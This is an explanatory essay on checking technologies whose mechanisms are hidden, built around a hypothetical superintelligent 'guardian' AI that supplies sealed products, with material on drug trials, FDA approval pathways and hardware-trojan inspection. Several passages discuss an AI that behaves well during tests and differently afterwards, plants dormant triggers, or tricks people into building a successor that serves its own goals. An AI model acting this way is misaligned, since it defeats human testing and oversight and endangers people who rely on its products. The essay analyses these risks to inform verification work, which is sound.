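# Checking the safety and efficacy of technologies whose mechanisms are hidden

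## What it means to check a technology nobody can explain

A technology has a hidden mechanism when the people who use it or check it do not know how it works. Some medicines are like this, as are commercial products whose makers keep the recipe secret. Checking such a technology means finding out whether it does what its maker claims, and whether it does anything else, without the explanation that an engineer or regulator would normally ask for first.

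The hardest case is hypothetical and comes from the debate about very capable AI. In it, an AI system far more capable than people, here called the guardian, does hazardous research itself, on pathogens for instance, and tells nobody what it learns. It hands over only finished products, such as a vaccine or a machine. The appeal is that people would benefit from the research without the knowledge behind it reaching anyone careless or malicious. But they would have to decide whether to use products that no human could explain. No such system exists, though parts of the arrangement have precedents, one of them eighty years old.

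### Why the guardian cannot publish

Anyone who receives such a product will want to know how it works, but the guardian cannot tell them, because the arrangement exists to keep that information from people.

The explanation of a harmless product can be dangerous. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that deep understanding of nature is "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics helped bring about semiconductors and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without the weapons. He particularly fears what he calls a recipe for ruin, a technology cheap and easy enough for almost anyone to make and capable of killing most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but scientists working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, publicly gave up the work because immune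 systems might not recognise such organisms. A guardian that understood airborne infection well enough to stop it would presumably also understand how to make it spread faster.

Nielsen tells a story that counts against letting the guardian publish just the safe part. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one method of building a bomb was so easy that he would rather not explain it. Taylor held back the method, but after McPhee printed his remarks, at least two people worked out plausible designs. A finished product gives a similar hint, because it shows that the problem has a solution.

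It may also be unsafe for the guardian to confide in a few trusted inspectors. In an earlier essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (2024), Nielsen recalls the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. The case explains why a guardian that took its task seriously might refuse to tell even a few cleared inspectors. But one case does not show that confidential inspection generally fails, and Nielsen allows that biodefence programmes may have prevented much worse attacks.

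Keeping the mechanism secret would be pointless if people could learn it by opening the casing, so the guardian has to seal the products it supplies. The seal also prevents inspectors from examining the mechanism.

Nielsen doubts that anyone can keep this understanding secret once such capable systems exist, because others will build more of them. The guardian arrangement depends on no rival system rediscovering what the guardian is hiding, which is a large assumption. If one does, the secrecy will only have delayed the spread of that understanding. People would still have to decide what to do with the products while the secrecy lasted.

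### Earlier versions, run by people

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), an American plan for the international control of atomic energy, proposed a similar arrangement with a human institution as the guardian. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the dangerous plants, and do its own research on atomic explosives so that it always knew which activities were dangerous. The Authority would lease nations plutonium or uranium that it had "denatured", or altered to make it hard to use in bombs. Nations could use this material in reactors whose designs the Authority had approved.

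The public had trouble judging how safe denatured material was because the technical facts were secret. Within weeks General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, had to call together a group of its scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, to clear up the misunderstanding. Their account, which the State Department released on 9 April 1946, explained the principle but withheld the details. Denaturing meant adding an isotope that ordinary chemistry could not remove. To undo it, a country would need separation plants. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, though the delay might shrink to some months if the plants already existed. The scientists wrote that denaturing was useful, but that no system of control could rest on it alone. This correction was possible because a dozen people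 outside the proposed Authority knew the secret facts and could explain in general terms what followed from them, but there would be no such group for a guardian's product.

Forty years later the engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), designed a physical version of the same separation. He feared that somebody would use assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, to make a device that copied itself without limit. But scientists and engineers would still need freedom to experiment, so he proposed a sealed assembler laboratory. It is the size of a thumb, with a computer in its base and a work space at its centre no wider than a human hair. Shells of diamond composite, layers of sensors and a small demolition charge surround the work space. Any attempt to break in or out sets off the charge, which destroys the contents. People may build whatever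 they like inside, "even voracious replicators", but only information can leave.

Useful designs could then go through what Drexler calls "a public review of their safety", after which limited assemblers would make them in the outside world. Limited assemblers produce only what their programs specify, and they cannot copy themselves or can do so only a fixed number of times. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit, retells the scheme and divides nanomachines into experimental devices, which stay in the sealed laboratories, and approved products, which have passed a regulator's inspection and may become cheap and abundant.

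Drexler did not say who would do the reviewing or how much they would have to understand. But his scheme makes sense only if the reviewers understood a good deal, and it gave them the means to do so. People would design the devices on a screen that showed every atom as a coloured sphere, and the complete design would leave the laboratory as information before anybody built the device outside. Under the guardian arrangement, by contrast, the devices come out while the information stays inside.

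The reversal undoes some of the reassurance in the older books. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, quoted in *Unbounding the Future*, held that devices unable to replicate need only the normal concern that any product needs. That is reasonable if reviewers have the plans and can see that the device has no means of copying itself, but reviewers who have only a sealed box must take even that on trust. Drexler's own chapter already strains the assumption that humans will understand the technology. He imagined automated engineering systems, running a million times faster than human engineers, that would spend a year designing defences against hostile replicators and so give them "a million years' worth of engineering advance". It is hard to picture a public review of such defences. Drexler hoped that AI systems could keep other AI systems in check.

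In December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They advised the public to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Outsiders cannot examine the weaknesses from the announcement, but the new standards are public and any cryptographer may try to break them. The two companies themselves say that cryptographic systems earn trust this way. The case is only a partial parallel to a guardian, which would keep its findings from everyone, whereas some people know what these weaknesses are. A guardian's replacement would also be closed to inspection.

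### Ignorance, secrecy and sabotage

Mechanisms stay hidden for different reasons, and the reason makes a difference to what a checker can usefully ask for.

Sometimes nobody knows the mechanism. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without an agreed account of how they act. In these cases the maker understands the mechanism no better than the regulator does. It can hand over every record it has and still be unable to explain the drug, so that inability is not a sign of bad faith.

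When a product relies on a trade secret, what it does is public, but the maker keeps how it works secret. The usual remedy is to let a few people inspect it in confidence. *Unbounding the Future* assumes something similar, in which sealed laboratories would keep their customers' work confidential but any product leaving them would have to pass inspection. This remedy works for trade secrets because disclosure would cost the maker money but endanger nobody, whereas the guardian's secret is dangerous if anyone knows it, even an inspector.

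Sabotage is a different kind of problem because the maker has built a function into the product without disclosing it. Chip engineers worry about hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits, and programmers about backdoors, which are hidden software functions that only people who know how to access them can use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if people asked an untrusted AI to help them design a safe successor, it might trick them into building one that served the untrusted AI's goals, for example by proposing code with backdoors they could not detect.

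The guardian says it is deliberately keeping its product's mechanism secret. It may also not fully understand the mechanism, if it found the design by trial and error. Honest secrecy and sabotage look the same from outside, because in either case the guardian would supply a sealed product and give an excellent reason for refusing to explain it. The refusal is therefore almost no evidence of whether the guardian is honest.

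### One sealed box and three questions

An invented example helps distinguish these things. The guardian supplies an air cleaner, a sealed box the size of a suitcase with a power cable. The guardian says that people who share a room with the box will not catch infections from one another through the air. It will not explain how the box works, because the explanation would help someone design a disease that spreads more easily, and the contents self-destruct if anyone opens the box. A city's health department has been offered ten thousand boxes for its schools and hospitals, and must decide whether to switch them on.

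The department will first want to know whether the box works. It can learn a good deal without knowing the mechanism by running a black-box test, which examines only what goes into a product and what comes out. For example, it could put air cleaners in half of its classrooms and identical dummies in the other half, and count the infections in each. But the department does need a specification, an exact statement of what the product must and must not do. "Stops airborne infection" is too vague because it leaves out which pathogens, how large a room, and for how many years. A specification that the box could clearly pass or fail might require it to remove 99 per cent of the live virus particles of certain named kinds from a room of 200 cubic metres within ten minutes.

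Whether the box does harm is harder to settle, because nobody can list every harm it might do. The department can measure ozone and noise and follow the pupils' health, but it will measure only the harms it thinks of. Nielsen's 2024 essay gives the example of refrigerators. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers changed to chlorofluorocarbons, which were far safer for people nearby, and it took decades to understand that these were destroying the ozone layer. A harm can also depend on circumstances that a test leaves out. Nielsen describes the Hiroshima bomb as essentially two inert bodies of material, each small enough for one person to carry, brought together in the right way. A tester who examined them one at a time, without knowing the physics, would have found nothing alarming. Similarly, ten thousand air cleaners across a city might cause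 harm that one in a laboratory does not.

Checking the box also means considering what its maker intends. Suppose the box works and has harmed nobody in five years, but contains a hidden function that stays inactive until a particular input, date or circumstance triggers it. The trigger might be a radio signal, a day in 2040, or the moment when most of the city's hospitals have come to depend on the boxes. Until then, the box behaves exactly like one without the hidden function, and a black-box test that does not happen to supply the trigger will find nothing wrong.

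The obvious approach is white-box inspection, which means examining the product's internal parts, code or structure. The seal prevents this here. Even if inspectors could open the casing, they would still have to recognise what they saw. Nielsen illustrates this problem with a thought experiment. A nineteenth-century military leader shown the Manhattan Project in 1945 could tell from its scale and secrecy that it was important, but he could not have worked out what the uranium was for because he knew only the physics of his own time.

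A well-meaning guardian might make a mistake and supply an air cleaner that injures people. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, the chapter of *Unbounding the Future* that contains the sealed laboratory, offers a rule of thumb for telling a mistake from a plan: "Crashes and explosions occur in machinery by accident, but complex new capabilities don't." If the department's box overheated, that would suggest a fault. If it turned out to hold a radio receiver wired to a reservoir of something toxic, a fault would be a poor explanation. The rule suits machines that somebody designs part by part, but it is less reliable for anything produced by search or training, where abilities can appear that nobody planned. It also doesn't help when the inspectors find nothing, since a guardian with bad intentions might well supply ten thousand harmless air cleaners to gain acceptance for whatever it meant to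 supply next.

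## The view that results in trials are enough

Doctors who prescribe drugs whose mechanisms are unknown have long been in the health department's position. They accept these drugs because researchers gave them to some patients and not to others, and compared what happened to the two groups. People who think that results are enough would treat the guardian's air cleaner the same way. They can accept that an explanation would be interesting, or useful to whoever designs the next product. But they claim that a well-run trial answers the user's question, and that an explanation adds less to the answer than most people suppose.

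### Finding an effect without knowing its cause

Suppose the department gave boxes to the schools that asked for them, and those schools had fewer infections that winter than the rest. This would prove little about the boxes, because the schools that asked may also have had smaller classes or better windows. An analyst can correct for class size only if somebody recorded it, and when nobody understands how a product works, it is hard to know what to record.

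Randomisation avoids this difficulty. The department takes 200 classrooms and has a computer pick 100 at random for live boxes, while the other 100 get dummies. The computer's choice doesn't depend on class size, windows or anything else about a classroom, including things nobody has thought of. Before anyone switches the boxes on, the two groups differ only by chance.

The classrooms with dummy boxes are the control group. The department needs them because infections rise and fall on their own, and a mild winter would make even a useless box look effective. Medicine has the same problem, but worse, because people tend to see a doctor when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved anyway. Both groups of classrooms go through the same winter, so the weather cannot explain a difference between them.

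Each classroom has two possible results for the winter: the number of infections it would have with a live box, Y(1), and the number it would have with a dummy, Y(0). The box prevents Y(0) − Y(1) infections in that classroom. Nobody can observe this difference, because the classroom goes through the winter only once. But the 100 classrooms with live boxes are a random sample of the 200, so their average is a fair estimate of the average of Y(1) across all 200. Likewise, the dummy classrooms give a fair estimate of the average of Y(0). The difference between the two averages therefore estimates how many infections a box prevents per classroom, on average, and the calculation requires no knowledge of what is in the box.

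The remaining possible explanation is luck. With eight classrooms, there are 70 ways to choose the four that get live boxes. If the box does nothing, each classroom will have the same number of infections whichever kind it gets, so the chance that the draw gives live boxes to the four healthiest classrooms is one in 70. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this argument in 1935 using the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk had been poured before the tea. His test used eight cups and didn't require him to know how she might do it.

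With 200 classrooms, the department can also measure the size of the effect. Suppose classrooms with dummy boxes average ten infections, those with live boxes average six, and individual classrooms typically differ from their group's average by about four. Luck would then typically shift the difference between the averages by √(4²/100 + 4²/100), or about 0.57. The department could conclude that a box prevents roughly four infections per classroom, with the true figure probably between 2.9 and 5.1.

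Knowing which boxes are live can bring back the bias that the draw removed. Teachers who know they have a live box may stop opening the windows, and a nurse who expects the boxes to work may not count a doubtful cough in a classroom with one. Blinding prevents this by making the dummies hum and give off warmth exactly as the live boxes do, so that neither the teachers nor the people counting infections know which is which. Drug trials use placebos, inactive pills that look like the real ones, for the same reason. The department would be wise to build the dummies itself, because dummies supplied by the guardian might slightly encourage infection, which would make the live boxes look effective.

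A trial still requires some knowledge of the world, though not of how the box works. Children from different classrooms share buses, so if the live boxes work, children in classrooms with dummy boxes will also benefit a little, and the trial will understate the effect. The usual remedy is to randomise whole schools or towns, but researchers need to know roughly how infections spread to see that this is needed.

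### Drug approval without a mechanism

American drug law reflects this view. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962 Congress also required them to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, which the statute defines as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA long took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials. In early 2026 two of its senior officials, Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, argued that "over-reliance on two trials no longer makes sense". According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the move away from two trials was likely to put more emphasis on the quality of each study and on biological plausibility.

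Drug approval does not require a known mechanism of action, meaning the biological process by which a drug produces its effect. Trapotsi, Hosseini-Gerami and Bender (2021) state this in *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, and note that a company with a well-understood drug can sometimes shorten or skip the middle phase of testing. If nobody knows how a drug works, the FDA's labelling rules require the manufacturer to say so on the label.

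Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, classified the mechanisms of 49 of the 583 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023 as "unclear", or about 8 per cent. For the European Medicines Agency (EMA), they counted 12 of 424, or about 3 per cent. Much of the gap comes from drugs that only the FDA approved, of which 32 out of 185 had unclear mechanisms. Lau and Seifert suggest that the FDA is more willing to accept drugs that scientists only partly understand, though companies also choose where to apply. The classification is Lau and Seifert's, not the FDA's, and "unclear" may cover anything from a complete mystery to a dispute between two good theories.

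Metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, entered clinical trials in the 1980s. Trapotsi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that its function was still unclear, despite some proposals.

In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium salts had calmed ten patients with mania. He had come to lithium by accident while investigating his suspicion that a toxin in the body caused mania. He was injecting guinea pigs with uric acid compounds, and chose the lithium compound because it dissolved easily. The guinea pigs became placid, possibly because they were ill. Lithium remained a treatment for mania even after his theory was abandoned.

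The Danish psychiatrists Poul Baastrup, Mogens Schou and colleagues published a randomised test of lithium in 1970. They either kept patients who were doing well on lithium on the drug or switched them to a placebo, without telling them which. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on placebo had relapsed, and none of the 45 on lithium had. The chance of all 21 relapses falling in the placebo group by luck, calculated as for the eight classrooms, is about two in a billion.

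Their trial measured what happens when people stop taking lithium, and stopping suddenly may itself bring on a relapse. Researchers could deal with this limit of the design by running other trials. When John Geddes and colleagues pooled five placebo-controlled trials with 770 participants in 2004, relapses were about a third less common on lithium, a real benefit, though smaller than the Danish figures suggest. Doctors also learned from patients' results how much to give, though they still do not know why lithium steadies mood. The useful level of lithium in the blood is close to the poisonous level, so they take regular blood samples and adjust the dose.

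### London's argument and the replies to it

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases of this kind to make a general argument about medical AI. Many people thought doctors should not rely on systems that diagnose accurately but cannot give reasons a doctor could follow. London replied that medicine had always relied on things it could not explain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard disagree with him in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), but they repeat his examples of lithium and of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They add others from the same debate, including penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy.

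London's argument also depends on a contrast between medicine and a field like structural engineering. Engineers understand loads and materials so well that a sound explanation of why a bridge will stand is good evidence that it will. Medical knowledge is much patchier, and convincing explanations are often wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would leave less cancer to return. Trials eventually showed that women who had smaller operations lived as long. Where theories are this unreliable, London argued, a tested result deserves more trust than the theory meant to explain it. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because insisting on explanations then means accepting less accurate tools, which harms patients.

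He thought that a good score was not enough to justify using an opaque system, and that doctors should use one only for the particular task it had been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

The argument changes slightly when applied to the guardian. London distrusted medical explanations because people's theories about the body are poor. The guardian's theory of airborne infection might be excellent, which would make its explanation very useful. But the health department won't get that explanation and can obtain only the result for itself.

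Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with unexplained drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque systems altogether. Their main objection is that accuracy does not guarantee benefit to patients. A diagnostic program may be right more often than any doctor and still do no good if doctors ignore it or misread its output. They cite studies of "algorithmic aversion", in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice after seeing it perform well, especially when they find it opaque. A slightly less accurate program that doctors understood might therefore help more patients.

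This is a good reason not to judge a program by its accuracy alone. It is hard to use as a reason not to judge by results, because it is itself a claim about results. A trial could settle it by giving some hospitals the opaque program and others the simpler one. For the air cleaner, judging by results means counting infections in real classrooms, not virus particles in a laboratory. If teachers distrust the cleaner and unplug it, the infection count will reflect that.

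Hatherley and colleagues also doubt that people must choose between accuracy and explanation. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simpler models can often match opaque ones, and that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without first showing that no understandable model performs as well. A city could apply the same rule to the guardian's products, and prefer ordinary ventilation or filters if they performed as well as the sealed box.

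Another objection is that lithium is a poor comparison for an AI that advises on individual patients. A doctor who prescribes lithium does not know how it works, but knows it is a sensible choice for this patient because trials included people of similar age with the same illness, and a known proportion of them improved. The doctor can explain this to the patient, who needs it to give informed consent and perhaps to put up with the side effects. When an opaque system recommends an unusual treatment for one person, there may be no trial of that treatment for that illness, and the doctor cannot find out which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. The objection has little force against ten thousand identical air cleaners, which the department can test as researchers tested lithium, but it would have much more against a guardian that designed a different medicine for every patient.

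### The case for wanting a mechanism as well

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that medicine does not, and should not, base causal claims on statistics alone. Their view, now called the Russo–Williamson thesis, is that establishing a causal claim normally takes two kinds of evidence. One is evidence of a correlation, meaning that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present and that confounding factors do not explain this. The other is evidence of a mechanism connecting the cause to the effect. The two complement each other, because a correlation may be a fluke or the product of an unnoticed bias, and a real mechanism may have no overall effect if another process cancels it out.

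A trial that the physician Leonard Leibovici published in 2001 shows why one might want to understand a mechanism as well as have trial results. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, divided them at random into two groups, and in 2000 had someone say a prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and shorter hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Readers generally took the result for a fluke because they could not imagine a mechanism by which prayer could affect the past.

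Someone who trusts results can reply that a surprising trial should be repeated, because flukes do not repeat. This seems correct to me, but doctors use their sense of what is plausible to decide which results need repeating. That sense would be a poor guide to the products of a far more capable designer, because nobody could be very confident that an effect was beyond the designer's ability. A health department would therefore have to rely on repetition more than doctors do.

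Whether lithium refutes the thesis depends on what "evidence of a mechanism" means. Psychiatrists accept that lithium prevents relapse but cannot say how, so if the phrase means knowing the steps from cause to effect, lithium is a counterexample, as are many other drugs. On a weaker reading, people need only a reason to believe that some mechanism exists, even if they do not know what it is. Lithium easily meets that requirement because it enters the blood and reaches the brain. The air cleaner also meets it, because it is a powered box that draws in air. The weaker reading therefore rules out Leibovici's prayers but gives the department no grounds for refusing the air cleaner.

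Mechanisms matter more after the trial, when people have to decide whether the result will hold for other patients. Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that Trapotsi and colleagues describe, attaches to a protein called HER2, which some tumours carry in very large amounts. Knowing this helps doctors and researchers in two ways that knowing only the percentage of patients helped would not. Doctors can give the drug to patients whose tumours carry the protein and spare the rest. When a tumour stops responding, researchers can check whether a mutation has changed the place where the drug attaches, in which case another drug may be able to act on the same chain of signals at a different point.

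Similarity between products is a weak substitute for this knowledge. The diabetes drugs troglitazone and rosiglitazone have similar structures. Troglitazone damaged some patients' livers and was taken off the market. Rosiglitazone followed as an alternative, and researchers later linked it to heart disease. Trapotsi and colleagues report that the exact reasons for this difference are still not fully understood. If the guardian offered an improved version of its air cleaner, good results with the first version would be weak evidence that the second was safe.

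Doses and durations raise the same difficulty. A trial of one box per classroom over one winter is not evidence about two boxes in a small hospital ward, or about a box in its eighth year. An engineer who understood an ordinary filter could predict much of this from its airflow and how fast it clogs. Without knowing the mechanism, the department needs a new trial for each new use, and some harms are too rare or too slow for any practical trial to detect. The guardian could help a little without revealing the mechanism by specifying the room sizes, temperatures and number of years for which the box will work. Testers could then concentrate on the edges of that range, though they would still know nothing about how the box performs outside it.

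### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who think trial results are enough reply that medicine has tried acting on mechanisms, sometimes with terrible results. The best-known case concerns heart attack survivors. Some have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and they are more likely to die suddenly. Cardiologists in the 1980s reasoned that an extra beat could set off a fatal rhythm disturbance, so a drug that suppressed the extra beats should save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them very well. The FDA had approved both for rhythm disorders, and doctors were prescribing them.

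The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs helped heart attack survivors live longer. The investigators recruited survivors who had extra beats but few or no symptoms. They first tried drugs on each patient and used heart recordings to check whether the extra beats had mostly gone. Only patients whose extra beats had been suppressed in this way entered the main trial. The investigators then randomly assigned them either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo.

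The organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial in April 1989, and Debra Echt and colleagues published the full figures in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs had more than doubled the death rate, and most of the extra deaths were from disturbances of rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. This was probably because both drugs slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract, which can start a dangerous rhythm in a heart that is scarred or poorly supplied with blood.

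CAST is strong evidence against accepting a mechanism in place of a result. It does not refute Russo and Williamson, who ask for both, because before CAST nobody had shown that the drugs prolonged these patients' lives. It also shows that results can mislead when a trial measures the wrong outcome. Encainide would have looked successful in a trial that counted only extra heartbeats. Because the investigators counted deaths, they found that the drugs increased mortality, and they would have found this without knowing how the drugs worked.

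Trapotsi and colleagues draw an almost opposite lesson from Dimebon, an old antihistamine that researchers tested against Alzheimer's disease because they believed it stabilised mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Early trials were promising, but a large later one found no effect on patients' thinking. Independent researchers then traced the early improvement to the drug's action on histamine and serotonin receptors. Trapotsi and colleagues argue that studying the mechanism properly at the start would have prevented the failure. Doing so might well have saved years and money, but the mistake was another wrong theory about a mechanism, and the large trial exposed it.

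Regulators still sometimes accept evidence that a drug's mechanism is working in place of evidence that patients benefit. Lau and Seifert describe the case of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that clears deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped both large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed. The FDA nevertheless approved the drug in 2021 because it reduced the deposits, on condition that Biogen confirm the benefit later. The EMA refused to approve it, partly because the agency found too little evidence that removing amyloid helps patients.

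### Letting a mechanism replace part of a trial

Some diseases are too rare for a trial like CAST. In *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (November 2025), Prasad and Makary proposed that knowledge of the mechanism should make up for some of the missing evidence for these diseases. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products.

Their model was the case of a baby known as K.J., who was born without a working version of the enzyme CPS1, which caused ammonia to build up to dangerous levels in the blood. Researchers quickly made a therapy to correct K.J.'s particular mutation, and doctors treated the baby with it. Afterwards K.J. could reportedly eat more protein and needed less medicine.

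The law firm King & Spalding lists the conditions for the pathway in *FDA Leaders Propose New “Plausible Mechanism Pathway”* (2025). The disease must have a specific genetic or molecular fault clearly connected to the symptoms, and the treatment must target that fault. Doctors must already know how the disease develops without treatment. The developer must show that the treatment changed its target, using a biopsy where that is reasonable and animal studies otherwise. Patients must also improve. The FDA would consider approval after "success with several consecutive patients with different bespoke therapies", and the developer would keep collecting data after approval.

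Here, knowing the mechanism substitutes for two things a trial would normally provide. If a disease always gets worse in the same way, its known course can serve as the control group, and an improvement is unlikely to be luck. A known mechanism also lets the FDA combine evidence from patients who received different products. If two children with different mutations get different treatments, one child's recovery counts as evidence about the other's treatment only because both treatments work by the same known process. A sealed product could not qualify on either ground, because the health department cannot identify a fault that the air cleaner corrects and has no basis for counting the guardian's last product as evidence about the next.

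The weakness of the pathway is the small number of patients. If a treatment killed 8.3 per cent of the people who took it, as the CAST drugs did, there would be about a 42 per cent chance of seeing no deaths among the first ten. King & Spalding also question what the pathway adds for a patient in K.J.'s position, because K.J. was treated under existing rules for giving unapproved drugs to individual patients, and the FDA very rarely refuses such requests.

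By December 2026 the idea had moved some way towards practice. In February the FDA issued non-binding draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), which deals mainly with genome editing and RNA-based therapies. AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026) describes the framework as a route for cases with too few patients for a randomised trial. A second FDA draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed on 27 October, with comments open until 27 November. Among other things, it covers developers who test several variants of a product under a single application. Makary no longer leads the agency. On 1 December Gardner's *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026) reported that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the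 rest of President Trump's term, which makes the future of non-binding drafts harder to predict.

### What the comparison with drugs leaves out

We don't know how lithium works as a drug, but a chemist can check that a tablet contains the right amount of lithium carbonate. The 1938 Act did not require manufacturers to explain a drug's mechanism, but it did require them to give the FDA a full list of the drug's components and a full description of how they made it. FDA inspectors also visit the factories. Even under the plausible mechanism framework, where a product may be meant for one child, the FDA expects developers to show that they can manufacture it to regulatory quality standards.

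Without these checks, a trial would provide much weaker evidence. The results of a drug trial are evidence about next year's tablets only because next year's tablets are the same substance. The department has no such assurance about sealed boxes. It could choose the trial boxes at random from the ten thousand already in its warehouse, to guard against the guardian sending good boxes for testing and bad ones for use. But that would not cover the next delivery, and the department still could not tell whether two boxes that performed equally well had the same parts inside.

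Anyone can also investigate an unexplained drug. Independent researchers could work out what Dimebon does because they could obtain the compound and test it. Somebody may yet explain lithium, but the air cleaner would destroy itself before anyone could find out how it works.

The most important difference is that a drug does not behave differently because it is being tested, though its maker may try to influence the results. In November 2026, the FDA accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations" and rejected its treatment for a muscle-wasting disease for the second time (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). Lau and Seifert describe how FibroGen changed its analysis of trials of an anaemia drug after the fact in ways that made the results look better. In both cases the problem was in the data or the analysis, which other people could examine.

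That suspicion would be reasonable for the air cleaner. Randomisation works because the draw is unrelated to anything about the classrooms, so it accounts for every difference between them, known or unknown. It doesn't account for differences between the winter of the trial and later winters. Drug regulators can usually ignore that problem because a lithium ion behaves the same way in a trial as outside one. But a designer far more capable than the people running the trial could build an air cleaner that behaves differently after the trial.

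## The view that the object must be inspected against a trusted design

Security engineers who work on computer chips assume that somebody in the supply chain may have made a chip behave well only during tests, so they do not rely on watching it work. They open it and compare its contents with a design or sample they know to be clean. Walendy, e7p and Becker ask the customer's question in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk for a general audience: "Who guarantees that the chip we order is the chip we get delivered?"

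### Why ordinary tests miss a trojan

Most hardware trojans have two parts. The trigger detects some rare condition, and the payload then does the damage, such as leaking an encryption key or shutting the chip down. The US Department of Defense first publicly warned of the threat in 2005, and several research groups have since manufactured chips with trojans to show that the threat is real. Unlike faulty software, a chip with a trojan can't be patched after it is sold, so its owner can only replace it.

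Factories test their chips for defects, such as a broken connection, by feeding in signals and checking what comes out. Defects usually cause wrong answers to ordinary inputs, but a chip with a dormant trojan gives the right answers. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need up to 585 years to try them all. The tester also has no way to shorten the search, because they can't tell from the chip's normal behaviour which number matters, or whether the trigger is a number at all.

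A trojan can enter a chip at several points. Most companies that design chips own no factory. They draw up a layout, a file that gives the position and shape of everything on the chip, and send it to a specialist manufacturer called a foundry. A dishonest employee, a block of circuitry bought from another firm or a corrupted design program could introduce a trojan into the layout before it is sent. Somebody could also alter the file on its way to the foundry, or change the chip during manufacture, packaging or transport. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, point out that inserting a trojan might take only one person with access to the files.

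An inspector who opens the chip can find the extra circuitry without guessing the number that triggers it, because the circuitry is there whether or not anything has set it off. But the inspector has to know what the chip's circuitry should look like, and the engineers use the layout file for that.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) published an unusually complete account of such an inspection, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, with all their images and software. They examined four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers indicate newer, denser chips.

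A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform a simple operation. These cells sit in the bottom layer, under many layers of wiring, so the team reached them from the back of the chip. They ground away silicon with a computer-controlled mill, removed more with a chemical etch, and photographed the exposed cells with a scanning electron microscope. This took between 23 and 53 hours per chip, for an area of one or two square millimetres. Software then stitched several thousand pictures into one image.

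The team then aligned this image with the layout file, which gives the name and place of every cell. Stitching had bent the image slightly, so they corrected its perspective before cutting out a picture of each cell. Where the layout showed only filler, which occupies space and performs no logic, the software looked for the bright dots of vertical connectors, a sign that somebody had added a working cell. It also compared the picture of each working cell in the layout with a reference picture for cells of that name. If a cell looked different from others with the same name, somebody might have replaced it.

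To make the test fair, one group planted ten changes per chip and another searched for them without knowing where they were. The first group could not alter chips that already existed, so, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, it altered the layout files instead. For the purpose of finding differences, this comes to the same thing. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

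| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

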